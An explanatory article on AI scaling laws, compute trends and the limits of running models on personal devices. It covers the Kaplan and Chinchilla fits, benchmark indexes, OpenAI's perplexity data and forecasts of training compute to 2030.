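# Will AI capability gains keep coming from centralised training? Scaling laws in the data centre and their limits on personal devices

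## Where AI models are trained and where they run

A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer first trains the model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and people then run it to get answers. Training has so far taken place mostly in large data centres controlled by a few companies. Models often run in these data centres too, but a small enough model can also run on a laptop or phone.

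For over a decade, the most dependable way to get a better model has been to spend more on training. The *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. It is disputed whether this growth can continue, and whether it will matter as much once people can run good models on their own machines. Both questions concern the future of centralised training, which means training a model on tightly connected chips that one organisation controls, in one data centre or a few linked ones.

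### One model, from data centre to laptop

Gemma 4 12B, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, is a convenient model to follow because its developers have published most of the steps. The "12B" stands for roughly 12 billion parameters, which are the numbers the model multiplies its input by. These numbers contain everything the model has learned. They start as more or less random values, and training software adjusts them.

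The model receives its input as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Gemma 4 has a fixed vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Gemma 4 was pretrained on web documents, code, images and audio from up to January 2025. The software feeds the model a stretch of text, and at every position the model outputs a probability for each of the 262,000 tokens that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) gives a figure of 12 trillion tokens for the 12B version of Gemma 3, the previous generation.

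After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good answers, and then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Gemma 3's later training used several kinds of RL. The Gemma Team describes the later training of Gemma 4 as similar, with the significant addition of a "thinking mode", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

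A finished model is essentially a very large file of fixed parameters. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 4 12B takes up 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory, more than many laptops have. Google therefore offers a quantised version, which stores most parameters with about four bits instead of sixteen and takes up 7.65 GB. Such coarse rounding can make a model worse, so the team simulated it during training to help the model adapt. Google claims in its developer documentation that the quantised version performs nearly identically to the original.

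Both versions are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run them. A user downloads the file from a site such as Hugging Face and opens it in a free program such as LM Studio. The program then performs inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. It splits the user's question into tokens and uses the parameters to calculate probabilities for the next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Inference doesn't change the parameters or require a connection to Google.

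### Why training stays in one place

Google trained Gemma 4 12B on 12,288 of its own AI chips, known as TPUs, because a single chip would take far too long. The difficulty of training lies largely in making so many chips work as one machine. The team arranged them as 48 replicas of 256 chips each. Each replica processes its own share of the text and calculates proposed adjustments to the parameters. The replicas have to combine these adjustments before the next step, since otherwise they would become 48 different models.

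Pooling the adjustments ties training to a building. Google's first report on the series, *Gemma* (2024), describes chips wired directly to one another in blocks of 256, called pods, with the data centre's internal network carrying the updates between pods. Adjustments for 12 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to about 24 GB per step. In a current eight-chip server from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, the links between chips carry 3.6 terabytes a second for each chip, so 24 GB passes in about a hundredth of a second. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need about 32 minutes for each step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Decentralised training, which uses computers with many owners connected over the ordinary internet, therefore has to cut this traffic enormously.

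Such close coupling also makes a run fragile, because a local failure among the chips can hold up all the others. The Gemma Team reports that these interruptions used to delay training by many minutes. For its larger models, Google now uses a system that drops the failed block of chips and continues within seconds. Memory is another obstacle to training outside the data centre, because the software must store intermediate results and a running record of past adjustments as well as the parameters. Even fine-tuning, a light form of further training on a finished model, has "drastically higher" memory requirements than inference, according to Google.

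Developers are building larger AI data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and links this growth to the training of more capable models. These sites also run a great deal of inference, so their size is not a direct measure of the size of any one training run.

### What inference needs

Inference has a much simpler requirement than training. The machine needs enough memory to hold the model's parameters, plus some for the conversation. For Gemma 4 12B, a conversation of 32,000 tokens adds only 0.28 GB. Speed matters less than memory, because a slow model is still usable for some purposes, while one that does not fit is usually unusable.

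MacRumors' *iPhone 18 to Pack 12GB of RAM for Smarter Siri Features* (2026) reports that Apple's most powerful on-device model requires 12 GB of memory, so the iPhone 17 Pro can run it but the ordinary iPhone 17, with 8 GB, cannot. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. One Gemma 4 model uses about 4 billion parameters at a time, but all 26 billion must be held in memory.

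The table below compares the main classes of machine. Edge devices are machines in the user's hands, such as phones, laptops and desktops, rather than servers in a data centre. The specifications come from MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026), Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications*, NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page and the specifications of the NVIDIA server already mentioned. The figures for the largest site come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The model sizes are estimates that assume four-bit quantisation at about 0.62 GB per billion parameters, the rate Gemma 4 achieves. They also assume the model can use half the memory of a phone or laptop, because other software needs memory too, and three quarters of the memory of a graphics card or server.

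| Machine | Memory | Power | Rough size of model it holds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 18 Pro) | 12 GB | a few watts (general estimate) | 10 billion parameters | MacRumors |
| Laptop (MacBook Pro) | 16–128 GB | 70–140 W (supplied adapter) | 13–100 billion | Apple |
| Top gaming graphics card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 575 W | 40 billion | NVIDIA |
| Single server (DGX Rubin NVL8, eight chips) | 2,300 GB | about 24,000 W | 3 trillion | NVIDIA |
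| Largest data centre by power (Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle) | in the order of 100 million GB | about 1,037,000,000 W | memory sets no practical limit | Epoch AI |

The power and memory figures in the last row are estimates. Epoch AI estimates power from evidence such as satellite images and permits, and it expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The power figure is what the site could draw, and actual use may be lower. The memory figure is rougher because it is scaled up from NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site, which lists 40,000 chips with 12 million GB of memory in total, and other chips carry different amounts. The site with the most computing capacity is a different one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips.

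For local use, the important gap is between the laptop and the server. The Gemma Team reproduces a June 2026 ranking in which people compared the answers of different models without knowing which was which. Every open-weight model ranked above Google's 31-billion-parameter model had between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the smallest of these needs more than 370 GB, nearly three times the memory of the best-equipped MacBook Pro. Anyone may download these models, but few people own a machine that can hold them. Google's model takes 19.2 GB when quantised and fits on the gaming card.

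The latest hardware has done little to change this. The iPhone 18 Pro has the same 12 GB of memory as the phone it replaces, and NVIDIA's new server has the same 2.3 terabytes as its predecessor, the DGX B300. NVIDIA lists the DGX B300's power consumption as 14.5 kilowatts. The new server uses more power than that, and the increase has gone into speed.

### Who creates, who runs, who oversees

Arguments about whether AI will "decentralise" tend to conflate three questions: whose computers train the models, whether the models run on a server or on the user's own device, and who can oversee them. Oversight here means being able to see what people do with a model and to correct or withdraw it if something goes wrong.

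A model can be trained in one place and run in another. Google made the 12B version of Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes this method for the previous generation. If someone downloads the 12B model, quantises it and runs it on an offline laptop, its capability still comes from centralised training in Google's data centres, which produced both the teacher and the small model. Google can no longer see how that person uses the model, and it cannot take the model back.

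The loss of oversight matters because developers do not rely on training alone to keep their models safe. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes layered safeguards, some built in during training, some applied when a company deploys the model and some that depend on monitoring afterwards. On the offline laptop, only the safeguards built in during training are certain to be present. *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on open-weight models from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that other people can fine-tune a released model to get round its safeguards. The Gemma Team writes that it remains committed to monitoring how people use its open models. It can presumably follow what they publish or discuss in public, but it receives no data from a disconnected laptop.

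Running a model locally does not necessarily remove it from oversight. Apple controls the operating system around its on-device models, and Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, describes an arrangement in which the system either keeps a task on the device or sends it to Apple's servers. A company in that position can change the model through a software update even if it never sees a prompt. Conversely, when a business rents servers to run one of the trillion-parameter open-weight models, the model runs in a data centre but its developer cannot see what it does there.

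There are three broad views on where AI is heading. The first is that larger central training runs will keep producing the gains, much as they have since 2020. The second is that each further increase in compute now brings less improvement, so this source of progress is declining. The third is that capability will move to phones, laptops and gaming cards, at least for routine or private work. Mitchell found hardware makers arguing for the third view at the Computex trade fair in June 2026, and notes that Intel, for one, has a clear commercial reason to do so.

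The second and third views often appear together, but either can be true without the other. Returns to training could diminish while the best models remain far too large for a laptop. Progress would then slow, and inference would stay in the data centre. Devices could also take over much of the everyday work while centrally trained models kept improving just as fast, particularly if the small models on those devices continued to learn from the large ones.

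## What the scaling laws say and how they have held up

Whether returns to training are diminishing depends on the measure. Researchers usually start with loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions, because they can calculate it for almost any model and text. A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Researchers find one by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to their losses.

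*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the average, over every token in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69, and one given a tenth contributes 2.30. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a choice among about seven.

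### The first power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, published the best-known early laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one factor held a model back, its loss L followed a power law in that factor:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters

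L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is training compute in petaflop-days, spent in the best way

The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a fall of 16%. A tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by about 20%, and a tenfold increase in compute lowers it by about 11%. These percentages are the same at every scale, so each trend forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

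Diminishing returns have therefore been part of the scaling laws from the beginning. If one tenfold step costs a thousand dollars, the sixth step after it costs a billion and reduces the loss by the same percentage. The laws became important because the return was predictable. A developer could fit the curve to cheap models and estimate an expensive model's loss before paying to train it.

The three quantities are related approximately by C ≈ 6ND, with C now in FLOP. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A compute budget therefore fixes the product of model size and data, and the developer has to decide how to divide the budget between them.

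Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

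### Chinchilla and its refit

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data. A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The best use of a compute budget is the combination of N and D that minimises the sum of the two penalties. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this combination in three ways, and each time found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, roughly as C^0.5. For a thousandfold increase in compute, that gives about 32 times the parameters,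 whereas the rule from Kaplan and colleagues gives about 155 times.

DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the industry's rule of thumb.

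Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the first study's error on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and which developers normally lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had measured losses partway through long runs, before the learning rate had come down, which made shorter training look worse than it was. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), instead traced much of the gap between the two results to the decision to leave out the parameters that store the vocabulary. These are negligible in a large model but can outnumber all the rest in a tiny one, as many of the 2020 study's models were. Porian, Wortsman, Jitsev and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), reproduced the old result and then arrived at the new one by correcting the compute counted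 for the model's last layer, an overlong warm-up period for small models, and training settings that did not suit every model size. They found that the learning-rate explanation was not essential. The disagreement was over extrapolation from small models, where counting errors can distort the trend even when the results appear to fit a straight line.

The Chinchilla formula had a problem of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, recovered the data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. The published constants fitted these points badly, and the published error margins were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. The old constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) were not even consistent with Chinchilla itself. For Chinchilla's budget they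 give an optimum of about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The refitted formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the optimum for the same budget is about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind used. The corrected formula is therefore consistent with the rule of thumb.

### What ten times the compute buys

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), so its size penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty is 0.0752. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.8172 gives a total loss of 1.974. The table repeats the calculation for ten and a hundred times the compute, dividing each increase equally between parameters and tokens.

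| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 0.069 | 1.886 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute, and removing 90% of it takes about 400,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

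The total loss is less encouraging, because it falls by only 2.7% and then by 1.8%. The last column could therefore be used to argue that scaling has stalled, and the one before it that scaling is going well. Which is the better guide depends on what the irreducible part, E, consists of. No reader can predict much of what comes next in a text. A sentence that begins "My sister's name is" could continue in thousands of ways, and training can teach a model the odds of each but not which one is right. If E measures this kind of uncertainty, everything a model could still learn is in the reducible part, and a fall of a few hundredths may represent a lot of learning.

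E is estimated from where the loss curve appears to level off, not observed directly. The refit changed the estimate from 1.69 to 1.82, a difference nearly as large as Chinchilla's whole reducible loss. The estimate also applies only to one body of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so a loss of 1.9 on web pages does not indicate a worse model than 0.9 on computer code.

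By the same formula, a 12-billion-parameter model has a size penalty of 0.150, so even with unlimited text its loss would fall only to about 1.968, just below Chinchilla's. Google nevertheless trained the 12B version of Gemma 3 on 12 trillion tokens, or a thousand per parameter, using roughly 1.5 times Chinchilla's training compute. By the formula, this is an inefficient way to reduce loss. It makes sense for a company that wants a model small enough to be cheap to run, because Chinchilla's optimum accounts for the compute used in training but not in inference.

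### Why the curves have lasted

There is still no settled explanation for why loss follows a power law. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* offers one based on a model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. A language model has to represent far more features of language than it has room for, so it stores them in overlapping form, which is known as superposition. The overlapping features interfere with one another, adding an error that is inversely proportional to the width. The model's layers reduce a different part of the error, mainly by averaging many rough estimates.

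This account fits the refitted Chinchilla formula surprisingly well. If a developer increases width and depth together, the number of parameters, N, grows roughly as the cube of the width. An error that falls as one over the width then falls as roughly N^−0.33, close to the refit's N^−0.35. One matching exponent is weak evidence, but it suggests that the slope comes from something basic about how these models store information and would be hard to change by better engineering alone.

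In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) asks why the laws have remained useful while nearly everything about training has changed. Lu argues that the compute in a scaling law is best understood as "logical compute", the work the model's mathematics requires regardless of how particular chips and software carry it out. On this reading, engineers can change the hardware and number formats without moving the curve. The practical burden of each further improvement also depends on these details, so it may grow more slowly than the curve alone implies.

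The curve itself can also move, because its constants describe one training method. A developer with cleaner data or a better model design gets a lower loss from the same N and D. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much training methods had improved. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly available model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models using different combinations of the two at several budgets. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. Better data had improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model recipes had improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed for the same result in 2019.

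Their largest budget was 10¹⁹ FLOP, almost 60,000 times less than Chinchilla's, and they could test only what companies and researchers had made public. The ratio between data and model improvements could be quite different at the frontier. Still, it is fairly clear that models have improved for reasons besides scale. A graph of progress over time combines the gains from scale with the gains from other improvements, which shift the scaling curve itself. This is a problem for almost all the recent evidence.

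### From loss to capability

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but they do not directly predict how well it will do the things people want from it, such as writing working software or answering a medical question.

Part of the difficulty is that a small fall in loss can produce a large rise in task success. Suppose a task requires 50 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of success is p^50, which is half a percent at p = 0.90, 8% at 0.95 and 61% at 0.99. The loss on those tokens falls gently, from 0.105 to 0.051 and then to 0.010. On a benchmark that gives credit only for a complete answer, the model would appear unable to do the task at first, then barely able to do it, and then able to do it more often than not.

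Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported sudden jumps in ability came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jumps turned into smooth curves. This makes the jumps less mysterious, but they still matter to users who need the whole sum to be correct.

Loss also averages over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict. A fall of 0.01 could mean that the model has become very slightly better at everything, or that it now gives the right answer 2.7 times the probability it did before on one token in a hundred, with no change elsewhere. If those rare tokens are the difficult steps in a proof, the model has learned something valuable, but the average loss is the same in both cases. So researchers can forecast a larger model's loss with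 some confidence and still have little idea what it will be able to do.

An alternative is to measure capability directly, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The highest score among models without this feature rose by 6 points a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a reasoning model, had reached 162.5.

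The trend is good evidence that capabilities have kept improving, and improved faster after 2024, but weaker evidence about why. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, concedes that the distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clear-cut. Within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, use more compute for inference and let models write out their reasoning, and the index can't separate the effects of these changes. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed an acceleration. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, was best fitted by a single straight line. WeirdML V2 is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, which would mean that some of the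 measured acceleration depends on the kind of task.

The overall trend also hides differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no change of pace that year, but their scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has investigated this second acceleration with access to Anthropic's internal information. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase is probably due to AI systems helping with the research. nostalgebraist asks why it could not be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement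 learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. The ECI scores alone fit both explanations.

The size of an ECI point depends on the statistical model behind the index, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. A straight line on this scale therefore shows steady progress only as the index defines it, and can't establish whether returns to compute are constant apart from that definition.

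### OpenAI's record of its own models

Until late 2026, outsiders had little recent data on pretraining loss at the frontier because companies kept it secret. That November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which reports the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase and kept that code out of training so that they could not have memorised it. Pachocki says OpenAI relies on this measure most to judge its progress in pretraining, and he would like companies to share it as a common measure when they agree on safety limits.

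GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models have scored below 0.8. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, which OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi recounts that Microsoft then tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code, with OpenAI's permission, and reported 0.819. The table converts these values into perplexity and the average probability (geometric mean) the model gave to the correct token.

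| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The average probability of the correct token rose by ten percentage points between a chatbot that could hold a conversation and a system that could do new mathematics. Pachocki emphasises that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. thezvi is sceptical that the lower loss caused the improvement in mathematics, because everything about these models was improving at the same time.

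METR fitted two straight lines to the data, one on each side of a break in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes one unreleased internal model. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The later rate is a fragile basis for any forecast because it rests on less than a year of models.

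The earlier rate is not very reliable either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year, but OpenAI released them only months apart. thezvi observes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. A single slow slope before 2026 therefore averages one large step and a long period in which OpenAI's pretraining hardly advanced by this measure.

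Pretraining loss leaves out much of the progress that the ECI measures. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 and GPT-5.2 a score of 153.3, a gain of 27 points during that pause, when the loss of OpenAI's base models barely moved. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, because writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't reduce its perplexity. Loss can also improve faster without a similar change in the ECI. The highest ECI score rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, or about 15 a year, with no obvious counterpart to the sevenfold acceleration in loss. The benefits may take time to appear, and the strongest models came later, but a company's loss and its models' benchmark scores can move at very different speeds for a year or more.

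The most serious limitation for the argument about scaling is that OpenAI plotted loss against date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. Raschka takes the data as proof that pretraining is not reaching a plateau, but says he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the new models fell further along the same curve as the old ones, scale would explain the improvement, but if they fell below it, OpenAI would have found better methods or better data. The published series shows that pretraining has progressed, but not how much of the progress came from larger runs.

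OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI systems have made "meaningful design contributions" to the latest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR should have treated a similar explanation as the default. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it completed a run codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI had more computing capacity than it was using for pretraining, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for this, because outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw does not claim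 to know that this happened. If it did, the steep part of the chart reflects OpenAI catching up, and the pace should slow once the backlog is gone.

Testing on code also makes the results harder to interpret, because a developer who adds more code to the training data will usually get a model that predicts code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Raschka thinks that some gains may still come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem and leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, because their training data makes code a poor test of their general ability. OpenAI also watches this number closely, so its researchers may over time have favoured methods that happen to suit this codebase.

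Even with the compute figures, one would need to know the floor, which is the inherent unpredictability of the held-out code and the equivalent of E in the Chinchilla formula. OpenAI says it does not know this value, and the size of the recent gains depends heavily on it. If the floor is 0.30, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the reducible loss, which at the rate in the Chinchilla example would correspond to about five times the compute. If the floor is 0.60, the same fall removed almost half, which would correspond to about forty times the compute. That rate comes from older models and a different kind of text, so neither figure is an estimate of what OpenAI did, but the difference between them shows that one cannot read the returns to scale off the chart.

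A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may also distort the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one vocabulary, and OpenAI moved to a larger one with GPT-4o. thezvi relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for the switch. A larger vocabulary generally covers the same text with fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If the new vocabulary needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95, cancelling two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected switch could make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were and exaggerate the contrast METR found. It would not explain the fall since February, unless OpenAI changed its vocabulary again.

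The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI admits, which makes each value less certain. Comparisons between models should be less affected, because every model was tested on the same code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi, who reports Ord's concern, doubts that it is right but does not rule it out.

Microsoft's result offers a partial check on OpenAI's scores. MAI-2 uses the same vocabulary as OpenAI's models, so its 0.819 is directly comparable, and Microsoft places it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's scores had fallen only because pieces of its codebase had leaked into its training data, another company's model would be unlikely to do so well, assuming that Microsoft did not train on that code. This supports the level of about 0.82, well below GPT-4's, but it can't confirm the further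 fall to 0.76, which only OpenAI has reported so far. Most other companies use different vocabularies, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that they may have to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, so how a model splits the text into tokens doesn't affect the comparison.

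## The case that large central training runs will keep producing the gains

The fullest public statement of this view is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned but whose conclusions are Epoch AI's own. *AI in 2030* argues that more training compute still lowers a model's loss, and that a lower loss still makes the model more capable. It also argues that chip makers, power companies and investors can supply the extra compute until 2030, and that developers have new uses for it in reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and research. If all of this is right, the largest models of 2030 will be trained with about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models at the time of the forecast, an increase similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

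Epoch AI assumes that a long trend will continue unless there is a clear reason for it to stop. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The invention of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, did not disturb this trend, so Epoch AI thinks another breakthrough is unlikely to disturb it within five years.

The companies' spending also suggests that large training runs will keep producing gains. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI has disclosed a data-centre power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount of the year before. Some of that pays for inference, and a company can misjudge its returns, but OpenAI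 is buying more compute after seeing the results of many experiments it does not publish.

### What "hitting a wall" could mean

The claim that scaling is "hitting a wall" can mean different things, which Epoch AI addresses separately. One is that loss no longer falls with compute in the way the scaling laws predict. There was little public evidence for this when Epoch AI was writing. OpenAI's perplexity figures have since shown loss still falling, though they do not relate it to compute.

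Loss could also keep falling while models improve less than expected at actual tasks. Epoch AI's main test of this was GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Across many models, a tenfold increase in training compute had been associated with gains of 14% and 19% on the same tests. At those rates, GPT-4.5's gains would correspond to roughly 25 times GPT-4o's training compute. OpenAI has not published the compute of either model, so the comparison is evidence against a collapse in returns but can't rule out a moderate decline.

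Epoch AI accepts a looser version of the claim, that each further step is harder to arrange because it needs more money, data, power and chips. Answering this requires an estimate of how much of each the world can supply.

### Power, chips and latency

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each constraint, including power, chips and training data, would allow by the end of the decade. Overall, it estimated that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible, some 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. Its estimate for training data was the least certain.

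| Constraint | What sets the limit | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | Nearby power stations and the local grid | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | One company's share of national data-centre capacity | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Packaging and high-bandwidth memory | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
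| Latency | Delays each time the chips exchange results | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

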